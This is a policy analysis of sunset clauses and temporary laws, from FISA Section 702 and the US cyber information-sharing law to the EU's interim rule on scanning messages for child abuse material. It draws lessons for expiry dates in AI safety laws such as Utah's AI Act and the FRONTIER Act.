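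President Barack Obama wanted the cuts to end only for people with the highest incomes, and could veto a bill that kept them for everyone. A law he signed in January 2013 made the lower rates permanent for couples with taxable incomes up to $450,000 and restored a higher top rate above that. The expiry date gave him some leverage, but not enough to undo tax cuts that most voters were used to. Congress later repeated the pattern when it set many of the 2017 personal tax cuts to expire in 2025, then made most of them permanent in July of that year.

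### The weapons ban and the independent counsel

The U.S. ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed on schedule in September 2004. It barred manufacturers from making certain semi-automatic guns, and magazines that held more than ten rounds, for sale to civilians, but let people keep those they already owned. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby wanted the ban to end, so it abandoned the bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said that he would sign a renewal, but House leaders did not hold a vote on one.

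The ban's expiry would cause little visible disruption. Manufacturers had adapted by selling modified guns, and they could sell the old designs again without giving up anything. The people who might have benefited from the ban could not know who they were. Evidence about its effects was also weak. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, reported in 2004 that it was too early for a firm judgement because so many exempt magazines were still in circulation. The exemption had made the law easier to pass, but it also meant that ten years was too short to test the ban.

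The independent counsel law lapsed because it had lost political support. After the Watergate scandal, Congress set up a procedure in 1978 for judges to appoint an outside prosecutor to investigate senior officials. Each version of the law lasted about five years. Congress renewed it in 1983 and 1987, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it lapse again in June 1999. Many Republicans had turned against it during the investigation of arms sales to Iran under President Ronald Reagan, and many Democrats did so when Kenneth Starr investigated President Bill Clinton. By 1999 both the Justice Department and Starr opposed renewal.

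The practice of appointing outside prosecutors continued after the law expired. Investigations already open could continue, and the Justice Department issued its own regulations for appointing special counsels. These were a weaker safeguard, under which the attorney general, instead of a panel of judges, would choose the prosecutor and could remove one for good cause. The regulations had no expiry date, and attorneys general have since used them for several prominent investigations.

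### Laws that Parliament and Congress split up

Legislators can also keep part of a temporary law and drop the rest. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Civil liberties groups and some members of both parties wanted tighter limits. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between devices and access to business records. A 2004 law's power over suspects with no known link to a foreign group expired alongside them.

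In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business records provision to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The three powers lapsed for about two days in June 2015, after Senator Rand Paul blocked a short extension. Congress then passed a law that restored them until 2019 and ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on further changes, although the government could still use them in investigations it had already begun.

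These powers had been renewed with changes before they lapsed. The expiry date helped the reformers because they could block an extension, but the programme had been secret during earlier renewals. Without Snowden's disclosure, most members would have had no public evidence to support ending it. A review date does not help much if reviewers cannot see how officials use the rule.

The sunset clause in Britain's *Coronavirus Act 2020* had mixed results. Most of the Act's temporary powers had a two-year limit, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Some Conservative MPs and civil liberties groups wanted the powers to end sooner, but the government won each vote. By March 2022 ministers no longer wanted most of the remaining powers and let them expire, but they extended a few, on courts, inquests and sick pay, by up to six months. Parliament later permanently expanded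 the use of remote court hearings, since courts had bought equipment and changed how they worked.

The expiry of the Coronavirus Act 2020 did less to end pandemic restrictions than its name suggests, because ministers had made most of England's lockdown rules under a permanent public health law from 1984, which they could still use.

### Section 702 lapses while the surveillance continues

Section 702 of the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* expired on 12 June 2026. Congress added it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, and that telecommunications and internet companies must then supply the data. The programme also collects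 messages between Americans and the targets.

The agencies rely heavily on the programme. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing uses information from it. Congress had renewed the programme several times, and Defense One (2026) describes the 2024 renewal as a two-year extension with reforms. Those reforms did not require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' information, which was the change critics most wanted.

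In the spring of 2026 the same dispute led to two short extensions. The critics welcomed one of them. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), an article published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the ten extra days as more time to fight for a warrant requirement. By early June negotiators were moving towards a three-year renewal with modest reforms. President Donald Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with a reputation for using public office against political opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice.

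Senate Democrats had enough votes to block a renewal of FISA Section 702, a US surveillance law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Some Republicans also opposed the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* reported that seven Republican senators joined the Democrats in opposing an extension, which failed on 5 June. The House also rejected an extension on 11 June. The law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

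The surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of collection in March, and a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The companies still have to comply, and Michigan Public put the possible fine for refusing at $250,000 a day. Supporters of renewal had warned that the programme would "go dark". The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* called this a myth and accused them of using it to push through a bill without reforms.

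Continuing surveillance under a lapsed law already had a precedent. The *Protect America Act* of 2007, a temporary forerunner of section 702, had a similar transition clause. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2008 the surveillance court decided it could still enforce orders the government had issued to a company before that Act expired.

Section 702 was still lapsed on 20 November 2026, but existing orders allowed collection until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew it before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics still insisted on major reforms. If nobody acts by March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

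The transition clause gave both sides about nine more months to negotiate. It also made a lapse easier to accept, because a no vote in June did not cut off the source of most of the president's briefing. A similar clause in an AI law could prevent a dangerous gap in oversight, but it would reduce the pressure to renew the law on time.

### A cyber law that keeps coming back

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to a safety rule, though it protects companies instead of imposing a duty on them. It lets companies share signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other and the federal government. They must remove personal information first. Companies that share under the Act are protected from lawsuits and antitrust law, and the information is exempt from public disclosure. Sharing is voluntary, and Congress authorised the arrangement for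 ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

The Act became well embedded as people built systems around it. A company that joins the government's automated sharing programme signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, so that warnings can pass between machines in real time. Industry associations use related arrangements to exchange information among their members.

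The Act nevertheless expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended a federal government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again on that date. Another funding bill restored it on 3 February, until 30 September 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*).

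As the September date approached, Congress turned to another temporary funding bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, gave the new expiry date as 11 December 2026, which is still current. By 30 November, legislators had not passed another funding bill, but Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a senator who expected an extension into February or March.

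| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force under its original ten-year term |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force after its first revival |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force after its second revival |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a further extension |

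The two gaps lasted a total of 45 days, so the Act was in force for about 90 per cent of the time between its original expiry date and early December 2026. The February law also applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an article on a law firm's website. Backdating can reassure a company that shared information during a gap, but it does less for one whose lawyers had advised it to wait, because it could not have known that the protection would return.

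Hardly anyone in the dispute wants the Act to end. A ten-year renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Paul wants the renewal to include a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035 and says Paul has not let any long-term extension go forward.

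Supporters have looked for a bill that Paul cannot easily hold up. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Banks and utilities were among the industries asking, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) puts the number of groups at 35 and notes that the House included an extension to 2035 in the defence bill it passed in July. The Senate's version had failed a procedural vote eight days earlier.

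Funding bills have extended the Act, but they have also tied its renewal to disputes unrelated to cybersecurity. It has lapsed twice without opponents having to win a vote against it, and both lapses ended when Congress settled a funding fight.

So far, information sharing seems to have survived the gaps better than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less without legal protection, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Such a loss would be easy to miss, because existing members would carry on much as before.

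This is one person's impression, and Daniel's members are companies that had already chosen to share information. But it is consistent with embedding, since a company that has paid for a server and signed an agreement has less reason to leave during a six-week gap than a newcomer has to postpone joining. An expiry date may therefore do more to stop a practice from growing than to end it where it already exists.

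The repeated deadlines have not led Congress to update the Act either. With each extension, legislators moved the date without settling the arguments over the text. The Act's definitions do not specifically address artificial intelligence, and Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal to give legislators time to revise it. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the cycle of lapses and extensions undermines the certainty needed to modernise information sharing.

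### Who could stop a renewal, and at what cost

The cases differ in how much power opponents had and in what would have happened on the day after a lapse.

| Law | Could opponents block renewal? | Immediate effect of a lapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism powers | Not while the government had a majority | Police would lose powers they used regularly | Replaced, then largely made permanent |
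| U.S. tax cuts | Yes | Most income tax payers would pay more | Permanent except at high incomes |
| Assault weapons ban | Yes | Makers could sell banned designs again | Lapsed |
| Independent counsel law | Yes, with few supporters left | Open investigations could continue | Lapsed, with weaker rules in its place |
| Last three Patriot Act powers | Yes | Open investigations could continue | Renewed with changes, then lapsed |
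| Coronavirus Act | No, until ministers stopped wanting most powers | Few, once the emergency had eased | Mostly lapsed, with some court changes kept |
| Section 702 | Yes | Collection could continue until March 2027 | Lapsed |
| Cyber information sharing | Yes, for a long renewal | Companies would lose legal protection for new sharing | Two lapses and three short renewals |

When a law ended for good or for a long period, its opponents could usually block renewal without causing an immediate loss that many people would notice. Obama could have vetoed an extension of all the tax cuts, but letting them all expire would have raised taxes for people he had promised to protect. The House leaders who ignored the weapons ban faced no comparable problem.

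Being embedded did most to help a measure survive when its expiry would have caused a visible loss. Taxpayers would have seen smaller pay packets, and courts would have had to give up remote hearings they used every week. Section 702 was at least as deeply embedded in the intelligence agencies' work, but its transition clause postponed the loss. Gun makers had also adapted to the weapons ban, but adapting gave them no reason to want it kept.

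In these cases, some opponents want the law to end, as the gun lobby did with the ban, while others want something in return for renewing it. Paul wants a speech provision, and most critics of section 702 want a warrant requirement. Embedding makes a law harder to end because more people will defend it, but it can help opponents who want a concession, because supporters will concede more to avoid a lapse. This helps to explain how a law with many defenders can lapse repeatedly, as the cyber law has, or come close to it, as the Texas Medical Board did.

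Whether a temporary law survives also depends on national institutions. A British government can usually renew one if it wants to, so the main danger to a useful AI rule there would be ministers changing their minds. An American rule could lapse even if most legislators supported it, as the weapons ban did despite majority support in the Senate.

A duty to test AI models would share the weapons ban's weaknesses, because its opponents would gain if it lapsed and the people who benefit from it could not tell that they do. The cyber law had much better prospects because both parties and the industries that use it supported it, but its latest renewal still lasted only about ten weeks.

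## The EU's interim rule on scanning messages for child abuse material

Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 let email and messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material without breaking EU privacy law. Like the American cyber law, it protects companies that act voluntarily, and it has also lapsed and come back. Lawmakers adopted it in July 2021 as an interim rule, to last three years while they wrote a permanent one. As of December 2026, they are still arguing about the permanent law, and a replacement interim rule runs until April 2028.

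The EU's scanning rule is the closest precedent for an interim AI safety rule with a fixed end date. Both cover technical checks that large companies run on their own systems, and in both cases lawmakers expect to know more by the time the rule expires.

### Matching and classifiers

The rule permits scanning but does not require it. The version now in force, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), describes the two main techniques companies use.

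Matching finds pictures and videos that somebody has already identified as child abuse material. A child-protection organisation confirms that an image shows abuse and adds its hash to a database. The hash is a digital fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the picture. When a user sends a file, the company computes the file's hash and looks for it in the database. The company reports any match to the police or to an organisation that works against child abuse.

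Classifiers are AI models that look for abuse images nobody has catalogued yet, or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Because a classifier estimates how likely something is to be abuse, it makes more mistakes than matching does. The regulation therefore allows tools that scan text to detect suspicious patterns only if they cannot work out what a conversation is about. It also requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it.

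### Why scanning needed an exemption

Companies scanned messages for years before they needed a special rule to do so. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, but at first it did not cover webmail or messaging apps. A new telecoms code brought them under the directive on 21 December 2020. From then on, a company that scanned its users' messages for abuse material risked breaking the law unless a member state had passed its own exemption.

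The 2021 regulation suspended two articles of the directive for companies that met its conditions. The EU's data protection supervisor noted in an opinion that the regulation gave companies no legal ground for processing personal data, so they still had to find one in the EU's general data protection law.

| Period | Did the EU exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Before 21 December 2020 | Messaging companies did not need one |
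| 21 December 2020 to early August 2021 | No |
| August 2021 to 3 April 2026 | Yes, after one extension |
| 4 April to 30 July 2026 | No |
| 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 | Yes, under a new regulation |

### The first gap

The European Commission proposed the exemption in September 2020, but Parliament and the member states did not agree on it before the telecoms code took effect. Companies had to choose between stopping their scans and taking a legal risk. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and the social network Yubo said they would continue.

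The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that receives most companies' reports, said reports linked to the EU fell by 58 per cent in the first 18 weeks. Facebook's decision could explain most of that fall, because the company had sent more than 90 per cent of the center's reports worldwide in 2020.

Facebook found that more than 90 per cent of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as, or very similar to, material reported before. A copy can still identify a new offender, but it seldom helps the police find a new victim, so a 58 per cent fall in reports does not mean an equal fall in useful leads. The first gap is strong evidence that losing legal protection can stop a large company's scanning almost overnight, but much weaker evidence of how many children were harmed as a result.

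### Three expiry dates

The 2021 regulation was due to expire on 3 August 2024. The Commission proposed the permanent law on 11 May 2022, which left more than two years to pass it. Agreement was much harder because the proposal went much further than the interim rule. It would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including those with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

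In February 2024, negotiators agreed to move the exemption's expiry date to 3 April 2026, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. The extension became law that April, three months before the exemption would have lapsed.

On 19 December 2025, 15 weeks before the deadline, the Commission asked for two more years. Its proposal said that this would let companies keep fighting abuse "without interruptions" until the permanent law was ready (European Commission). On 11 March 2026 Parliament backed a narrower extension, lasting only until August 2027, by 458 votes to 103 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Under its terms, companies could have kept matching known images but could have looked for new images or grooming only after a specific report, for example from a user (European Parliament).

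The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the existing rule without changing it. Talks failed on 16 March, and a spokesperson for the governments' side blamed MEPs for insisting on changes to the rule's scope (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). On 26 March MEPs rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April, although large majorities in both institutions had supported some version of it a few weeks earlier.

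### The same opposition, with a different default

The Council revived the bill on 2 July by adopting its own version, which sent it to a second reading in Parliament. At first reading in March, opponents had needed only a majority of the votes cast. At second reading, the Council's text becomes law if Parliament does nothing for three months. Rejecting or amending it takes an absolute majority of all MEPs, which the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) put at 360.

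On 9 July, 314 MEPs voted to reject the Council's text, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The opponents had three more votes than in March and again outnumbered the other side, but this time they were 46 short of the 360 votes they needed, so MEPs who abstained or stayed away in effect helped to pass the bill.

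The vote is unusually direct evidence that the default matters. Nearly the same number of opponents ended the exemption in March and failed to stop its return in July. (The two votes were on different texts, so some MEPs may have changed their minds in opposite directions.)

Opponents won a concession when MEPs voted to exclude any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". A last attempt to reject the amended text failed by 286 votes to 276. The Council, which in March had refused to change the rule's scope, accepted the amendment on 23 July. It cited the need to restore the legal framework quickly, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

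Only Hungary voted against, and Belgium abstained. France complained that the wording on encryption was "very broad" but agreed to it to avoid delaying the law (Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026)). The concession probably had little effect in the short run, because a company cannot read encrypted messages as they pass through its servers. The new rule also kept the later end date and let companies continue searching for new images and grooming without a specific report. On those points, MEPs who had wanted a narrower rule got less than they had asked for in March.

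According to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a page from a Norwegian guide to EU law, the regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 July. It took effect three days later, ending the second gap, which had lasted 118 days. If the new rule lasts until April 2028, the exemption will have existed, with one gap, for more than twice the three years lawmakers first planned.

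### What companies did in 2026

During the second gap, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said that they would "continue taking voluntary measures", according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, had stopped scanning in 2020. This time it may have expected lawmakers to restore the exemption, as they had in 2021. It also had fewer messages to scan, because it had begun to encrypt personal chats on Messenger by default in December 2023.

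The promise does not show how much scanning continued, because "voluntary measures" could include steps that do not involve searching private messages. The EPP Group, the centre-right bloc in Parliament, said in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that the lapse had left platforms "legally barred" from flagging abuse material. This describes what the law allowed, and companies may have gone further. But in its July statement, France spoke of letting alerts "resume", which suggests that at least some had stopped.

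The 58 per cent figure has no equivalent yet. Companies must publish their first reports under the new regulation, with the number of cases they found and their error rates, by the end of January 2027. The reports need only cover scanning done under the regulation, so they may leave out the gap.

### How well scanning works

Child-protection bodies argue that scanning finds victims and offenders the police would otherwise miss. On the day of the March vote, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about losing material that investigators rely on (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says matching is effective and preserves privacy. In December 2026 it urged Ireland, which is chairing the Council, to secure the permanent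 law "without delay" (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

Privacy advocates object that companies search everyone's messages to find a few criminals. They also doubt the technology, whose reliability more than 800 scientists and researchers questioned in an open letter before Parliament voted in March, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*. By 1 December, nearly 600 had signed another letter opposing the permanent law (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

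Each side's accuracy claims are more convincing for one technique than for the other. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop Microsoft's matching tool, has put the tool's error rate at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a company checking a billion innocent images would expect no false matches.

A classifier is very different, because most of the images it flags can be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion images show new abuse, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. It would find 900 real cases and raise about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. If it wrongly flagged one innocent image in 100,000 instead, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, and about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the material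 a company is looking for is very rare. Human review can keep most of the false alarms from reaching the police, but it also means that employees look at innocent people's private pictures.

Opponents also cite a finding by Germany's federal police that about 48 per cent of the roughly 206,000 reports they received from the American clearing house in 2024 did not concern a crime under German law. Such reports burden the people reported and the officers who check them. But the percentage is not the error rate of message scanning, because the reports also cover material from other online services, and an accurate match may show something that is legal in Germany.

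Birgit Sippel, the MEP who led Parliament's work on the extension, took a position between the two camps. Help Net Security quotes her argument that limiting scanning to known images and flagged material would help the rule survive in court. Given the evidence about accuracy, this was a sensible compromise. But matching cannot find a child whose abuse nobody has yet recorded in a database, and that child may be the one most in need of help.

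The benefit of scanning remains unsettled even after five years of the interim rule. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the German civil liberties group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's own assessment did not clearly answer whether mass scanning is proportionate. The new regulation requires companies to report in a common format and member states to publish the numbers of children identified and offenders convicted. This should produce better evidence, but there is still no comparison group.

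The review is also due too late. The Commission has until the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before the regulation expires, to report on how it has worked. In 2026, 15 weeks was not enough time for Parliament and the Council to agree on an extension. Lawmakers using a review to decide whether to renew an AI law would need its results much earlier, perhaps a year before the law expires.

### The permanent law in late 2026

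Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, which removes the most controversial part of the 2022 proposal. A sixth round of talks in September ended without a deal on voluntary scanning of private chats (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). At least nine governments want companies to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators would limit searches to known images and specific users, and would require a judge's approval.

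In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, says that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. The Commission regards Parliament's negotiators as extremely unyielding. Ireland considered bypassing them and approaching the leaders of the political groups, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable, though it denied having contacted the leaders. Governments were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next talks were due on 8 December.

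The interim rule affects how much each side will give up. It lets companies search unencrypted messages for all three kinds of material until April 2028, which is close to what the nine governments want. For at least another year, those governments are better off with no deal than with Parliament's terms. After that, the lack of a deal starts to favour Parliament, because the exemption will lapse unless MEPs and governments agree on something. Both sides therefore have a reason to wait, which may be why none of the expiry dates has yet produced a permanent law.

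But temporary permission has a drawback for supporters of scanning too. According to the diplomatic cable, the Commission believes that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning on a large scale across the EU. Uncertainty may also have discouraged newcomers under the cyber law.

### From a permission to a duty

When the scanning rule lapsed, companies lost a legal protection, so several of the largest had a reason to want it back, as did the police and child-protection charities. Despite this support, the rule lapsed for almost four months. A duty to test AI models would have less support from companies, so it would be more likely to lapse and less likely to return.

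A duty to test AI models before release would also face different opposition. The scanning rule intrudes on the private messages of people who are not suspected of a crime, and many MEPs opposed it on principle. Testing a model need not involve anyone's private messages, so the duty would face fewer objections about rights and more about cost, which legislators can often reduce by changing the details.

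Companies' behaviour during the gaps is harder to apply to AI. A company that kept scanning took a legal risk, whereas a developer that kept testing after its duty expired would only have to pay for the tests. Developers that find testing useful should therefore find it easier to continue than the messaging companies did, but those that tested only because the law required it would have no reason to continue. The messaging companies had also begun scanning before the EU exempted them, so their persistence is weak evidence of what companies would do with a practice that starts as a legal duty.

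The precedent fits best where an AI safety rule, like the EU's rule, would be a permission. Legislators might, for example, let AI developers share warnings about dangerous users without breaking privacy or competition law. If that permission expired, some developers would probably keep sharing and others would stop on their lawyers' advice, as Facebook did in 2020. Because there are so few large developers, one company's decision to stop could remove most of the warnings.

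## Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

Very few AI rules have reached their expiry dates. Utah appears to be the only place where legislators have had to decide whether to extend an AI law before it ran out, and the extension mainly covered an office and a testing programme. Most of the other dates are still in the future or appeared in bills that never passed.

AI laws also contain many dates that do something other than end a rule. The table lists the main examples, grouped by what happens on each date.

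| Effect of the date | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a duty or an office | Utah's AI policy office | 1 July 2027, moved from 1 May 2025 |
| Ends a duty or an office | Developer duties in a U.S. House draft of June 2026 | Three years after enactment |
| Ends relief from rules | Freeze on state AI laws, proposed in 2025 | Ten years after enactment, but the Senate removed it |
| Ends relief from rules | Preemption in the same House draft | Three years after enactment |
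| Ends relief from rules | Waivers under a U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| None, though the rule is "interim" | China's generative AI rules | No end date |
| Starts a duty | EU rules for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for most, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| Starts a duty | Colorado's AI law | 1 January 2027, moved from 1 February 2026 |

### Utah's one-year law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. People in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, had to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI instead of a human, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Chatbots in Check*. The Act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax state rules temporarily while a company tests an AI product.

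The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill dates from 24 February 2025 and became law on 25 March, five weeks before the Act was due to expire. The bill would take effect as soon as the governor signed it if two-thirds of all members of each house voted for it. With a smaller majority it would take effect on 7 May, six days after the Act had expired, so a late renewal can need more votes than an early one.

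The bill gives no reason for the extension. In the same session, the Utah Legislature passed a companion bill that moved the same date and rewrote the disclosure duty. Professionals must now volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or legal advice. Legislators therefore reconsidered the law's substance as the deadline approached, though they might have done so without one.

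The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) applies the new date only to the chapter that contains the office and the testing programme. The disclosure duty is in another chapter, so it should continue even if the legislature does nothing in 2027.

Some companies are starting to benefit from the office. In January 2026 a health company, Doctronic, began using AI to renew some prescriptions in Utah under an agreement with the office. Such companies have a good reason to defend the office, and hardly anyone has a strong reason to close it. The 2025 extension kept an arrangement that companies liked, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a costly duty on AI developers.

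### Three years for duties and preemption alike

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Licensed outside auditors would check the companies twice a year. The draft would also give a federal AI standards centre a basis in law and stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

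All of these provisions would expire three years after enactment. The draft's whistleblower protections have no expiry date. The draft would also extend the 2015 cyber law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, it would expire three years later. Preemption would begin immediately, but developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so the main federal duties would apply for only about two years. The head of the standards centre would send Congress recommendations every January from 2028. The first set would arrive just as the first frameworks and audits were falling due, and the third on the day the law expired. Congress would therefore have only the second set to rely on, covering about one year of experience. That set would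 arrive a year before the deadline, which is much better than the nine weeks allowed under the EU's scanning rule.

Because the federal duties and preemption expire on the same date, developers and safety groups would both lose something if neither were renewed. Developers would escape the federal duties, but states could again enforce their own laws on AI development, possibly leaving developers with several sets of duties instead of one. Safety groups would see the states regain their powers but would lose the federal audits. A lapse is therefore less likely than it would be for a duty that stood alone.

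This balance might not last, because each part of the draft has its own sunset clause. Congress could renew preemption and let the duties lapse, or do the reverse. A developer that found the audits especially burdensome might accept a return to state law, since California's frontier law does not require outside audits.

### A permanent bill with temporary orders

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, developed from the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill dropped the three-year limits, so the developers' duties and preemption would both stay in force until Congress repealed them. The sponsors had narrowed preemption to state rules on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients'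 *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a favourable commentary, acknowledges that preemption drew the most criticism in the earlier draft.

The bill relies on review clauses instead. A senior Commerce Department official would review the regulations on safety frameworks at least once a year. The official would also review the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers at least every two years. One threshold is the amount of computing power used to train a model. The official could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. A permanent duty could therefore cover less and less of the risk without anyone voting to end it.

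The bill's important expiry dates are on the emergency orders that could halt work on a model. The Commerce Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and could then issue a final order for 90 days. Renewals are unlimited, as long as the Secretary finds each time that the danger remains. Stopping a model for a full year would take at least three renewals, but each needs only one official's agreement, so a renewal should be easier to get than an extension of an Act of Congress.

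But a missed deadline could be hard to fix. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. The bill also generally prevents any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary's staff let an order lapse by mistake, the developer could resume work on a model that is just as dangerous as before. Allowing the Secretary to reissue a lapsed order within a few days would solve this problem without making the orders permanent.

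The bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senate negotiators have been working on their own draft, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

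### State laws with reviews but no expiry date

California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, has no expiry date. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, but the law stays as it is unless the legislature amends it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, also has no expiry date.

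Congress is a greater threat to these laws than any expiry date. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the June draft could have overridden all three state frontier laws, including the one in Illinois. Under a three-year preemption, the states would not need to repeal their laws and could probably resume enforcing them when it ended.

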